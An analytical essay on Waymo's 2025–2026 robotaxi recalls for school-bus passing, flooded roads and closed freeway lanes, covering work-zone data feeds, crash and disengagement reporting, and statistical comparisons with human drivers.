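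A release also has to preserve what the previous version did well. In regression testing, developers run both versions through a large library of scenes and examine the differences. There is too much driving for people to review, so Waymo built an AI model called the Critic to detect bad driving. Waymo runs it on the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and on tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo says it also uses the Critic's assessments in training. If the Critic was trained on recordings with few lane closures, it could miss the driving software's mistakes at closures.

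Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (June 2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant updates. In the August 20 release, new predictions set off an older feature and made some cars drive past stopped school buses. Testing either part separately might not have revealed the problem. Waymo does not explain in its recall report how the release passed its tests.

Companies also install new software in stages, so that a fault appears in a few cars first, but this is a poor way to catch rare faults. Suppose a fault causes each car to commit one violation every 1,000 days of driving, on average, and the company first updates 150 of its 3,000 cars. It should expect to wait almost a week for the first violation, but to see three a day once the whole fleet has the software. Waymo dates the first known school-bus event to September 22, after it had installed the release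 on most of its cars.

### The case for fleet learning

Human drivers have nothing like a fleet-wide update. A driver who learns to read a confusing ramp closure cannot pass that skill directly to everyone else on the road. Waymo (2023) described its own updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". For a lesson from one closed lane to protect every car, five things have to be true:

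1. The company notices the failure.
2. It finds the cause.
3. The fix covers the whole class of failures, including cases that the company has not logged.
4. The fix harms nothing else.
5. Every car receives the fix.

If each of these held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

The best-supported claim about fleet-wide updates is that every car receives the fix. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to rely on individual owners to install updates. It reported reaching every affected car in both the school-bus recall and the June freeway recall. However, some cars still run the old software during a staged installation, and Waymo's updates don't fix Zoox's or Tesla's cars.

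Noticing a failure is harder. On September 22, Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on too early. Engineers identified the underlying fault in October, while investigating a rise in such events. They also had outside evidence from police, who had been issuing citations since September 25. According to the NTSB, the Austin bus that a Waymo passed in January 2026 had cameras to film vehicles that ignored its stop arms. Few work zones have anything similar. A car that drives through an empty closed lane at night and hits nothing may draw no complaint.

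Waymo found a specific cause for the school-bus fault but has published much less about the others. It left the cause field blank in both its freeway report and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers flooded roads. In the flooding report, Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. It did not explain why the planner kept the car moving.

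The August 2025 release shows that an update can also do harm. Even a well-aimed fix can have side effects. With Waymo's school-bus hotfix, a car waiting for a bus might fail to make way for an ambulance behind it. A stronger penalty for crossing cones can make cars stop at lane shifts, as in the earlier example.

The later events in Austin and Atlanta are the best evidence on whether a fix covers the whole class of failures.

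### School buses in Austin

*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, December 11, 2025) reports that the Austin Independent School District had recorded 20 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the district counted five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, so some of these cars may still have been waiting for it. The last citation that Waymo links to the fault dates from November 14.

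An unfinished installation can't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. With the earlier 20, they make 24, which matches the district's mid-January total as reported in Ekbatani's (2026) *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB mentions another violation on January 14.

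Waymo's November hotfix removed one reason why its cars might pass a school bus, but the January 12 violation had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote agent. The causes of the December violations are not public. A photograph with Ekbatani's article shows Waymo testing its software on the district's buses that month, so the company was still working on the problem after the fix.

NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026 to find out whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. That could still have happened if the update made the cars much less likely to pass each stopped bus, because the original fault was widespread for only about two months and the period since the fix lasted a year. To measure the change, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

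Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios. This could be true even though violations continued, since five human drivers also passed the bus on January 12. Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police instead compared the cars with drivers who had been cited, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of people cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

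That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a fleet meets far more stopped buses than one person does. If Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and police counted each as a separate driver, at least 176 would have clean records despite the 24 violations. But the argument for fleet learning is that the whole fleet, like a single driver, needs only one lesson, and Waymo's cars kept committing violations after that lesson.

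Keeping Waymo's cars off the road during school runs could have prevented violations at those times, whatever their cause. On November 20, the district asked Waymo to do this from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The request would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, though a narrower ban on streets along the bus routes might have been less disruptive.

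### Floodwater in Atlanta

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map edits to keep cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood. Four days later, it decided on a recall. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not yet described a final remedy.

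On May 20, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo drove into the water and got stuck. Waymo had a way to keep cars off flooded roads, but it relied partly on information that came too late. Flash flood advisories are one of several inputs to the company's weather monitoring, and Waymo said the flooding came before any advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

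Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo. Her commute, usually 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it then took the lane with more water, although cars were getting through more easily in the other lane. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car manually twice. Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving, so the agent may have suggested a path that the car followed.

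Knudsen's car was in a church car park, whereas the defect in the recall report concerns cars on faster roads that detect the water and slow down. A car that enters water at normal speed has probably either failed to detect it or judged it shallow enough to cross. Teaching cars to stop after detecting deep water would not correct either error.

Waymo did not tell the newspaper how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather service would forecast. Road closures pose a similar problem, because a schedule of planned roadworks can't include a lane that police close after a crash.

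After the storm, Waymo imposed a much broader restriction, suspending service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo resumed service in Atlanta the following week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that this was too soon and that companies should first have to show that their cars can drive safely in bad weather.

### Koopman's criticism of quick fixes

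In June 2026, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, criticised Waymo's response to all three problems in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argues that each time, the company kept operating after a quick fix that it said had handled the problem, and further incidents followed. In the freeway case, the quick fix was the set of measures Waymo introduced between the Phoenix entries in April and the Bay Area entries in May.

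Koopman concludes that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice", because a company can't track every hazard in real time. He also thinks Waymo should have begun an urgent review after the first Phoenix entry on April 11, before five more cars entered eight days later. He asks why anyone should trust the next quick fix, and whether others have failed without a recall or news story.

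Koopman's explanation fits the floods and the Phoenix closures, where Waymo depended on knowing about a hazard in advance. It doesn't fit the school buses as well, because Waymo found a specific cause there and changed the driving software, so keeping track of hazards was not the problem. Koopman also writes that all three recalls came only after several events spread over weeks or months. But in the flood report, Waymo lists one event and says it decided to recall four days later, although it may have left out earlier events.

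Koopman wonders whether these fixes are hard to get right because Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning. The school-bus report offers little support for this, because Waymo's engineers could trace the fault to a change in prediction and its effect on a known feature. The same interaction could also occur in a fully modular system.

The strongest evidence for his wider concern came after he wrote. Waymo took longer over its June software for closed lanes, which its Safety Board reviewed twice, yet eleven more entries followed in the autumn. More time for testing did not solve the problem, at least on that occasion.

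A partial fix still has value. If an update prevents half of the entries into closed lanes, it does so in every car for as long as the software keeps that ability. No campaign to retrain human drivers could reach everyone so quickly. This is a good reason to keep updating the software, but it doesn't justify putting passengers back on freeways before there is good evidence that the fix works. A Waymo executive, criticising rivals' systems, told Axios that AI in the physical world has no "refresh" button and that people have to live with the consequences of its errors.

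### When every car makes the same mistake

Sharing software spreads errors as well as improvements. Suppose ten cars pass each of 100 lane closures, all with different human drivers who each have an independent 1 per cent chance of entering the closed lane. We should expect ten entries in total, scattered across the closures. The chance that at least one closure has three or more entries is about 1 per cent.

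Now suppose the ten cars are robotaxis with identical software, which handles 99 of the closures correctly and misreads the other one every time. The total is still ten entries, but all of them happen at the same closure. Engineers call this correlated failure. The average error rate is 1 per cent in both cases, so it does not reveal the difference in danger to the work crew, which now has ten cars entering its closure in one night.

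Real robotaxis don't behave quite so uniformly, because each car meets different traffic and sees the cones from a different position. But Waymo's entries came in groups, with five in Phoenix on April 19, seven in the Bay Area on May 18 and three near Burlingame in November. We would expect such grouping from a software fault, but it doesn't prove there was one, because some of these closures may have confused human drivers too.

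Correlated failure also makes fleet-learned maps less reliable, because reports from cars with the same software are not independent. If the software mistakes a row of cones on the shoulder for a lane closure, the second and third cars are likely to repeat the first car's false report, and the operator may then close an open lane to the whole fleet.

However, the same similarity is a good reason for an operator to act on a single failure. If one robotaxi enters a closed lane, the next car with the same software may well follow, whereas a second human driver would probably not repeat the first one's mistake. The operator should therefore reroute the other cars at once, without waiting to find the cause. If three cars are due to reach a closure ten minutes apart, a restriction imposed within five minutes of the first entry would keep the other two out. This works only if someone notices the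 first entry while the car is still in the closed lane or soon after it leaves.

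## Advance notice of closures from road authorities

Waymo's cars entered planned closures in Phoenix in April 2026, mostly on Sunday, April 19. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Weekend Freeway Travel Advisory* (2026) listed two full closures for that weekend, on northbound State Route 51 and eastbound Loop 202, along with the ramps leading to them. Several other ramps were due to close on Sunday night. NHTSA's recall report doesn't name any freeway, so only the date connects these closures to Waymo's cars.

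North Central News listed the State Route 51 closure as upcoming, alongside night work due to start on April 14, so the public apparently had at least three days' notice. People can plan a trip from a notice like this, but a robotaxi's routing software needs the same information converted into coordinates and times in a fixed format.

### The Work Zone Data Exchange

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for publishing roadworks as a data feed, a file that other computers download repeatedly. The US Department of Transportation (U.S. DOT) launched it because many road agencies already kept such data, but each in its own way, so the data was expensive for carmakers and navigation companies to use. According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the format was modelled on the one public transport agencies use to share their timetables. U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange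 for Automated Vehicle Safety* lists the navigation app Waze among the early data users, along with Uber and Embark, which were developing self-driving vehicles at the time.

Agencies adopt WZDx voluntarily. In 2021, U.S. DOT awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to help them set up feeds. Its registry now lists 25 agencies, including Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, and the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, a Bay Area planning agency. The registry lists neither Caltrans nor Arizona's transport department, but Arizona's traveller information service, AZ 511, also offers a WZDx feed, according to its *API Documentation*. The Bay Area's feed existed by 2024, when it appeared in the commission's *511 Data Exchange Specification* (2024).

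Both regions where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026 therefore have public feeds. It is unknown whether those feeds contained the closures, and Waymo does not mention WZDx in its recall report.

### One closure as a record

The table shows the State Route 51 closure as a simplified WZDx record. The road, place and times come from Arizona's advisory, and the other values are invented. The fields follow *Work Zone Documentation* from OHGO, Ohio's traveller information service, and *Schema Structure* from Rekor, a traffic-data company.

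| Field | Value | How an operator could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Road and direction | State Route 51, northbound | Match the closure to one side of the freeway |
| Location | A line of coordinates from the I-10 interchange to Colter Street | Find the affected lanes in the map |
| Location method | Estimated from the named junctions | Leave a margin at both ends |
| Start | 2026-04-18, 04:00 UTC | Stop routing cars there from 9 pm on Friday, Phoenix time |
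| End | 2026-04-20, 12:00 UTC | Consider reopening the route after 5 am on Monday |
| Vehicle impact | All lanes closed | Remove the stretch from every route |
| Start verified | No | Treat the start time as a plan |
| End verified | No | Look for evidence that the crew has left |

WZDx requires a start and end for each work zone, but the fields showing whether these have been verified are optional. An agency marks a time as verified when a person or device has confirmed that the work started or ended. It marks a position as verified when a GPS-equipped device has measured it.

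Small mistakes in such a record can send a car into the closure. If a clerk typed the local times but labelled them UTC, the closure would appear to end at 10 pm on Sunday in Phoenix, seven hours early. The record also covers only the freeway itself, although Arizona's advisory lists all ramps from I-10 and Loop 202 to northbound State Route 51 as closed. Routing software could detect that a ramp leads only to the closed freeway if its map connects the two correctly. A separate record for each ramp would be safer, especially since Waymo's cars entered the Phoenix work zones by driving past ramp-closure signs.

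A partial closure takes more work to describe. *Creating a WZDx Feed* requires a publisher that gives lane details to list every lane, open or closed, and to split the event wherever the lanes change. If a crew closes the right lane until midnight and the left lane afterwards, the publisher therefore needs at least two records.

Before a trip, an operator's dispatch software can use the data to avoid routes that depend on a closed ramp. If a closure appears during the trip, the software can send the car a new route or have it slow down and look for cones. Slowing down and looking for cones is useful when the record gives only an approximate position, because the car doesn't need the exact location where the taper begins.

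### Devices that send their own position

Notice of a planned closure is much more useful once equipment at the site confirms it. Manufacturers now fit arrow boards, beacons and other roadside equipment with GPS and a data link. When a crew parks a connected arrow board and switches it on, the board can send its position and arrow direction, and the agency can mark the closure as started.

*Connected Work Zone Implementation Guide and Standard v01.00 Validation Report* (Insignares and Gonzales, 2026) collects answers from three state transport departments and three companies about such equipment. Colorado combines planned closures recorded by staff at its traffic centre with data from connected arrow boards and from trackers on construction vehicles. Ver-Mac, which makes roadside devices, also supplies GPS beacons and modules that workers carry. It says that its feed reflects a change within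 a minute and that its devices send regular health checks. Those checks matter because a board that has stopped transmitting may have a flat battery, and the lane beside it may still be closed.

The devices mark only a few points in a work zone. An arrow board near the start of a taper doesn't show where the last cone stands, or whether the crew has moved the cones since parking the board. Ver-Mac also complains that the device feed leaves out ordinary signs, such as those for a lane shift or the end of the work zone. It thinks agencies have been slow to use device data to confirm which jobs are under way.

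In Florida, contractors confirm lane closures themselves. They submit each closure for approval, activate it in a notification system when they start it, and remove it when they finish. This costs less than fitting every board with a transmitter, but it depends on someone remembering to update the system, even at the end of a night shift.

### Roadside radio and the Pennsylvania project

A roadside radio unit at a work zone can also send messages directly to a unit in an approaching car, using cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) communication. The car then doesn't have to download a feed from a distant server.

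*Evaluating C-V2X Performance and Coverage in Work Zones* (Sun, Wagh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far these messages travel on a test track and at real road sites. The longest range with a clear line of sight was 2,260 metres. In work zones, the range was typically about 500 metres because buildings, hills, plants and construction vehicles blocked the signal. The sites also had few high places for an antenna and often had no power supply.

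At 65 mph, a car covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds and the full 2,260 metres in 78 seconds. Seventeen seconds is enough to change lanes in light traffic, though the first advance warning sign gives 54 seconds. A crew could put the radio next to that sign, but would then need more units to cover the work zone itself.

Pennsylvania is testing whether such messages help a self-driving car. *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*, from the state's transport department (PennDOT), describes the study, which has $8.4 million in federal funding. PennDOT chose 17 common work-zone layouts and three kinds of help: radio links, special coatings that make markings and devices easier to detect, and up-to-date HD maps. Penn State maps each work zone with its own vehicle and sends the map to Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving car. The tests move from simulation to a closed track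 and then to live roads, where PennDOT plans to try at least three layouts, one of them on a limited-access road.

The latest track tests described in U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* used two layouts. One was a closure that required the car to shift across two lanes, and the other was a single lane shared by both directions under a temporary traffic signal. The researchers tested the car on each layout with and without C-V2X to isolate the radio's effect. The goal was to match an attentive human driver.

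U.S. DOT gives no success rates for either condition, and PennDOT's project page lists planning documents but no final evaluation. The researchers build or map the work zone themselves, so the messages should be accurate. Even a good result would therefore leave open the hardest practical question: whether the messages would still be accurate in everyday use, when the data would come from a contractor with other work to do.

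### How accurate and timely the feeds are

Caltrans told Insignares and Gonzales that it receives about 72,000 requests for lane closures each month and, after screening, enters about 50,000 of them in its Lane Closure System. The data feed reflects a change about one or two minutes after someone enters it in the system, but any delay in entering it adds to that time. If a crew sets out cones at 9 pm and nobody updates the system until 9:40, the feed is more than 40 minutes late.

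Caltrans says it checks the locations, times and lane impacts of closures with software and by hand, but it gives no error rate. At 50,000 closures a month, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 500 closures with errors. Caltrans also listed late updates, inaccurate data and gaps in geographic coverage among its problems.

Its WZDx work is still in the "research phase", and it has no plan to move to the newer Connected Work Zone standard, which the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) published in December 2024 to succeed WZDx. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at UC Berkeley, was more positive, telling Johns in June 2026 that agencies working on highways were actively feeding data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Both may be right, since an agency can publish closures on a public map or through a regional feed while its own WZDx feed is still a pilot.

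Official testing has so far checked the format of the data. In January 2026, ITE and its consultants tested Colorado's work-zone feed and Ver-Mac's device feed against the new standard. For Ver-Mac, they downloaded the feed, plotted it on a map and ran a program that checked for missing or badly structured fields. The feed passed the seven-minute test. Nobody compared the data with the road, so the feed would have passed even if it listed a lane as closed that had reopened the day before. No robotaxi company took part.

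An older sample from Maricopa County suggests that end times marked "verified" also need checking. It lists the planned and verified end times of each work zone separately. The first five verified times, from late 2019, fall on different days but are all exactly 4 pm. Crews rarely finish at exactly the same time each day, so someone probably entered a standard time.

A useful accuracy study would send people or camera cars to a random sample of the closures in the feed, and would also search for closures the feed had missed. That search need not be very expensive, because Blyncsy, owned by the software company Bentley Systems, already identifies lane closures in images from passing vehicles.

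Downloading adds another delay. Colorado told Insignares and Gonzales that users have to keep requesting the feed and searching it for changes. If an operator checks the feed every five minutes and the agency takes two minutes to publish, a car at 65 mph could travel more than seven miles before the operator learns of a new closure. Colorado wants the standard to let agencies send changes to users as they happen.

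### Late crews, moved cones and unplanned closures

Roadwork that starts late does little harm, since a robotaxi only takes an unnecessary detour around a lane that the feed shows as closed. If the work overruns, however, the car may return to a lane where people are still working. An operator can protect against this by keeping every closure active for an hour or two past its planned end, unless someone on site has verified that the road is open.

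A record that names the wrong lane can be worse than no record. If the crew planned to close the left lane but closed the right one, a car that relies on the record will move right early, towards the workers. Its software should therefore follow the cones when they conflict with the record.

WZDx does not cover most emergency closures. ITS JPO, U.S. DOT's office for transport technology, put crashes, natural disasters and special events in a separate specification in 2023. Colorado has asked whether the new standard will cover closures unrelated to roadworks. In California, Sierra Daily News reports, local emergency officials can issue a temporary "do not enter" zone to robotaxi companies, whose cars must then stay out or leave. This suits a wildfire or a large crash scene, but it would have helped little during the traffic break on I-280, where patrol cars were closing the road as they moved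 along it.

Small local works are the other big gap. Most of the 25 agencies in U.S. DOT's registry are state transport departments, and only two are counties. If a plumber blocks a city lane with a van and cones for an afternoon, the closure may not be recorded anywhere.

These gaps affect how much weight a car should give to the absence of a record. In a hypothetical example, a car's sensors suggest a 0.3 probability that a lane is closed, and the feed wrongly lists 5 per cent of open lanes as closed.

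| Share of closures in the feed | Probability of closure if the lane is listed | Probability of closure if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.18 |

A listing is strong evidence of a closure in both rows. But if the developer assumes 90 per cent coverage when the true figure is 50, the car will treat an unlisted closure as far less likely than it is, and may drive between the cones. Coverage also varies by type of closure, so a single average for a whole city would be wrong for most types. The safest simple rule is to let the feed add closures but never let a missing listing override what the sensors have detected.

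### Who should bear the burden

The argument for giving road authorities the duty to give notice is that they change the road and know about it first. An agency can publish a single record that every operator can use, so each company doesn't have to piece together the same closures from press notices. Navigation apps can use the same data, which helps human drivers too. TRB's *Preparing Transportation Agencies for Connected and Automated Vehicles in Work Zones*, a set of national guidelines, already asks state transportation departments to prepare for these vehicles.

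But agencies would have to pay for this. Caltrans told Insignares and Gonzales that it needs staff and contractor training, technical guidance and help running feeds. A small county has the same needs and far less money. Its taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should fund data for a company that chose to run robotaxis on their roads.

The argument for placing the duty on operators is that they can keep their cars off the road until the cars are ready, while a road authority can't stop repairing roads. Human drivers also manage without a data feed, because they rely on cones and signs. In practice, California's DMV has taken this position, since the conditions Potter reports for Waymo's return to freeways don't depend on the quality of Caltrans's data.

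The operator should carry the final responsibility, because its cars will meet closures that nobody could have announced. A car that can handle those safely can also handle a planned closure missing from the feed. Agencies still have a narrower duty to keep their published records accurate, particularly the end times and lanes. Regulators could also require operators to use existing feeds, since keeping a robotaxi off a ramp that the state has listed as closed is much easier than recognising the cones.

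## How often changed roads cause failures, and compared with what

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, but the company has not published how many closures they passed correctly. Without that number, the failure rate could be one closure in 30 or one in 30,000. Official records don't include that number either, because regulators designed them mainly to count crashes, defects and breakdowns.

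### What the official records count

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies that run automated driving systems to report a crash to NHTSA if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had a listed consequence, such as an airbag deployment, a tow or enough property damage. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing.

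Crash data don't include a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing, so Waymo's eleven autumn entries should not appear there. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. A company can ask the agency to withhold its description of a crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

Even the published descriptions often omit details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, collected 2,450 crashes from these reports and used a language model to classify the operators' descriptions. The reporting form named a police agency in 512 crashes, but at least 237 of their descriptions didn't mention the police. A count of work-zone crashes based on the descriptions alone would therefore probably be too low.

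Recall reports include some events that didn't involve a crash, such as the thirteen in Waymo's June report to NHTSA. But a company files a recall only after deciding there is a defect, and it chooses which events to describe. Waymo lists none from its first five months of freeway trips with passengers, though some may have occurred.

California used to collect disengagement reports, which record when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off because of a failure or a safety concern. The latest release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), came out on February 20 and covers the year to November 30, 2025, before any of the known freeway entries. It also leaves out driving under deployment permits, which Waymo uses to carry paying passengers.

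Analyses of earlier disengagement reports don't give a figure for roadworks. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 6,584 reports from 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions, because companies reused wording. Ward grouped the reports by cause. The most common specific cause, with 1,926 reports, was a wrong prediction that led to a poor motion plan. Ward had a category for "incorrect maps" but none for roadworks, so a test driver's takeover at a row of cones could have fallen under maps, perception, prediction or planning.

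The US Department of Transportation (2024) had similar trouble with the 2022 and 2023 reports. Human drivers started an average of 86 per cent of the disengagements, some of them only as a precaution, so the number of disengagements depends partly on how cautious the drivers were. The department also sorted causes by the part of the driving system involved, such as perception or planning, which doesn't show where the car was.

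On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that require other data instead of disengagement reports. The table addresses whether the new data would include a driverless robotaxi that drives smoothly through an empty closed lane.

| What companies must report | Would the entry appear? |
|---|---|
| Crashes | No, because the car hits nothing |
| Immobilisations | No, because the car keeps moving |
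| Hard braking on roads of 35 mph or more | No, and the rule covers only test permits |
| System failures in which a test driver takes over | No, because there is no test driver |
| Police notices of a traffic violation | Yes, if an officer sees the entry and writes a notice |
| Miles driven | Only as part of the total |

The new rules improve on the old ones by covering commercial service and requiring mileage reports. But calculating how often cars enter closed lanes takes the number of closures, which the listed reports don't include.

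### Ten thousand work zones a day

When Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026, it said that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day" (quoted in SFist, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports the same figure. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week at about that time, so its cars went through a construction zone roughly once every 57 miles.

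The figure covers all kinds of construction zones. A car that passes a fenced-off pavement on a 25 mph street presumably counts, even if it never has to change lanes. Most of Waymo's operating areas had no freeway service, and many freeway work zones leave every lane open. Waymo also doesn't explain how it determined that each pass was safe. If nobody noticed that a car had entered a closed lane, the company could have counted that pass as safe.

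The effect on the estimated rate is large. Eleven entries are known for the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If the May figure still applied, Waymo's cars drove through work zones 400,000 times in that period. The shares in the table are invented.

| Share of passes that were at freeway closures | Closures passed or entered in 40 days | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
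| 1% | 4,000 | 1 in 360 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 1 in 36 |

The top row is certainly too favourable. Choosing between the other two rows would require a count of how often the cars encountered a closed freeway lane or ramp. Waymo could estimate that count by matching its trip records against the closure records of Caltrans and other road agencies, but the estimate would omit closures missing from the agencies' records.

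### How often human drivers fail

Work zones are dangerous when people are driving. The National Safety Council's *Work Zones* reports 850 people killed and 42,094 injured in US work-zone crashes in 2024. Deaths were down from 905 in 2023, according to ATSSA's *New statistics show decline in work zone fatalities*. CDC's *Highway Work Zone Safety* puts the total number of crashes at about 96,000 in 2022. The crash and injury totals are estimates from a sample of police reports, and the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Work Zone Data* warns that they may be too low.

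Most of the 850 people killed were not road workers. Drivers and passengers made up 673 of them, and 156 were pedestrians, a group that includes workers on foot. The National Safety Council, using labour records, reports that vehicles kill an average of 54 workers on foot in work zones each year. The CDC reports a much higher figure for 2022, with workers making up 105 of 136 pedestrians killed. The lower figure fits better with an analysis cited by the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse, in which workers were at most 38 per cent of pedestrians killed in work zones, which would be about 52 of the 136.

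None of these numbers measures how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The federal databases count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a human driver or a Waymo goes through the cones without crashing. They also include many crashes in which nobody entered a closed lane. The clearinghouse notes that it isn't known how many of the workers killed on foot were hit by motorists and how many by construction vehicles.

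Caltrans calls work zone intrusions a growing concern. In a 2025 survey described in Roads & Bridges' *AGC Survey Reveals Trends in Highway Work Zone Crashes*, 60 per cent of highway contractors reported at least one crash involving a motorist in their work zones within a year, and nearly a third reported five or more. But contractors with many crashes may have been more likely to answer, and the survey doesn't give how many cars passed through the work zones.

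The human death rate has the same denominator problem as Waymo's 10,000 a day. *WZPlanner* cites a federal figure of about one work-zone death per 4 billion vehicle-miles, but that includes miles on all roads, most of them outside work zones. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271 million miles would average about 0.07 work-zone deaths. Even at ten times that rate, it would have about an even chance of causing none. A robotaxi company with no work-zone deaths over that distance therefore can't use that record to show that its cars are safer than human drivers in work zones.

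A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would use cameras at a sample of freeway closures to count every vehicle that passes and every vehicle that enters the closed section. Both groups would face the same cones and traffic, and the same definition of failure would apply to both.

### A low crash rate and a repeated hazard

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than the human average. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

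IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by insurers, supports the direction of these results. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, with a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco.

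Jang found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in reported crashes had nobody inside, and that this explained about 42 per cent of the gap between crashes of automated and human-driven cars in how often someone was hurt. But empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because the company also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and its own airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.

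Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo uses human crash rates from surface streets and says its freeway mileage is too limited to analyse separately. The IIHS study excluded freeways because Waymo did not operate on them in the years it covered, according to Collision Repair Mag. The 95 per cent figure is therefore not evidence about freeway closures. Potter notes, however, that Waymo has cited its safety record in earlier disputes.

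A freeway crash would hardly change the figure even if Waymo included it. The 95 per cent reduction amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes, so Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. If a Waymo had also seriously injured a road worker in a closed lane, its total would have been four and the reduction would still be 93 per cent. The figure is an average over hundreds of millions of miles, so it is a poor measure of a hazard that arises on a few of them.

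A self-driving car can be very good at avoiding collisions but poor at recognising where it is allowed to drive. Waymo reports no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an estimated 54 for human drivers. This suggests that its cars rarely run into fixed objects. The freeway incidents are consistent with that, since the cars hit nothing in the closed lanes. A Waymo in a closed lane may therefore be less dangerous than a drunk driver there, but it could still hit a worker who steps out from behind a truck too close for any car to stop.

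Passengers and other road users benefit from fewer crashes, but freeway crews also bear the risk of cars entering their closures. Suppose 1 in 360 passing cars enters the closed lane, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and a Waymo passes the crew every ten minutes during an eight-hour night shift. With 48 Waymos passing each night, one would enter the closed lane about every seven or eight nights.

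### How many clean encounters would be enough

The calculation that applied to entries without a collision also works for closures passed without an entry. If a car has the same independent probability p of entering each closed lane it meets, the highest rate that n clean encounters leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the solution is

p ≈ 3 / n

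because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The table shows how many are needed to rule out lower rates, and how long a fleet would take to collect them.

| Rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | At 100 closures a day | At 10 closures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 8 years |
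| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 82 years |

A hundred closures a day would be 1 per cent of Waymo's 10,000 daily work zones. If the company could count all 10,000, it would reach the required 300,000 encounters in only 30 days, so the time needed depends heavily on the choice of denominator. A single entry along the way would raise the requirement to about 474,000 encounters.

Real encounters also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. When fifty cars with the same software pass the same well-marked closure, their passes are closer to one test than to fifty. Each software release may change how the cars behave at cones, so a developer can't just add up encounters from eight years of different versions. As long as Waymo keeps driverless cars off freeways, only test cars with a specialist behind the wheel can collect new encounters there. The specialist has to intervene when a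 car heads for the cones, and the company must then judge whether the car would have corrected itself.

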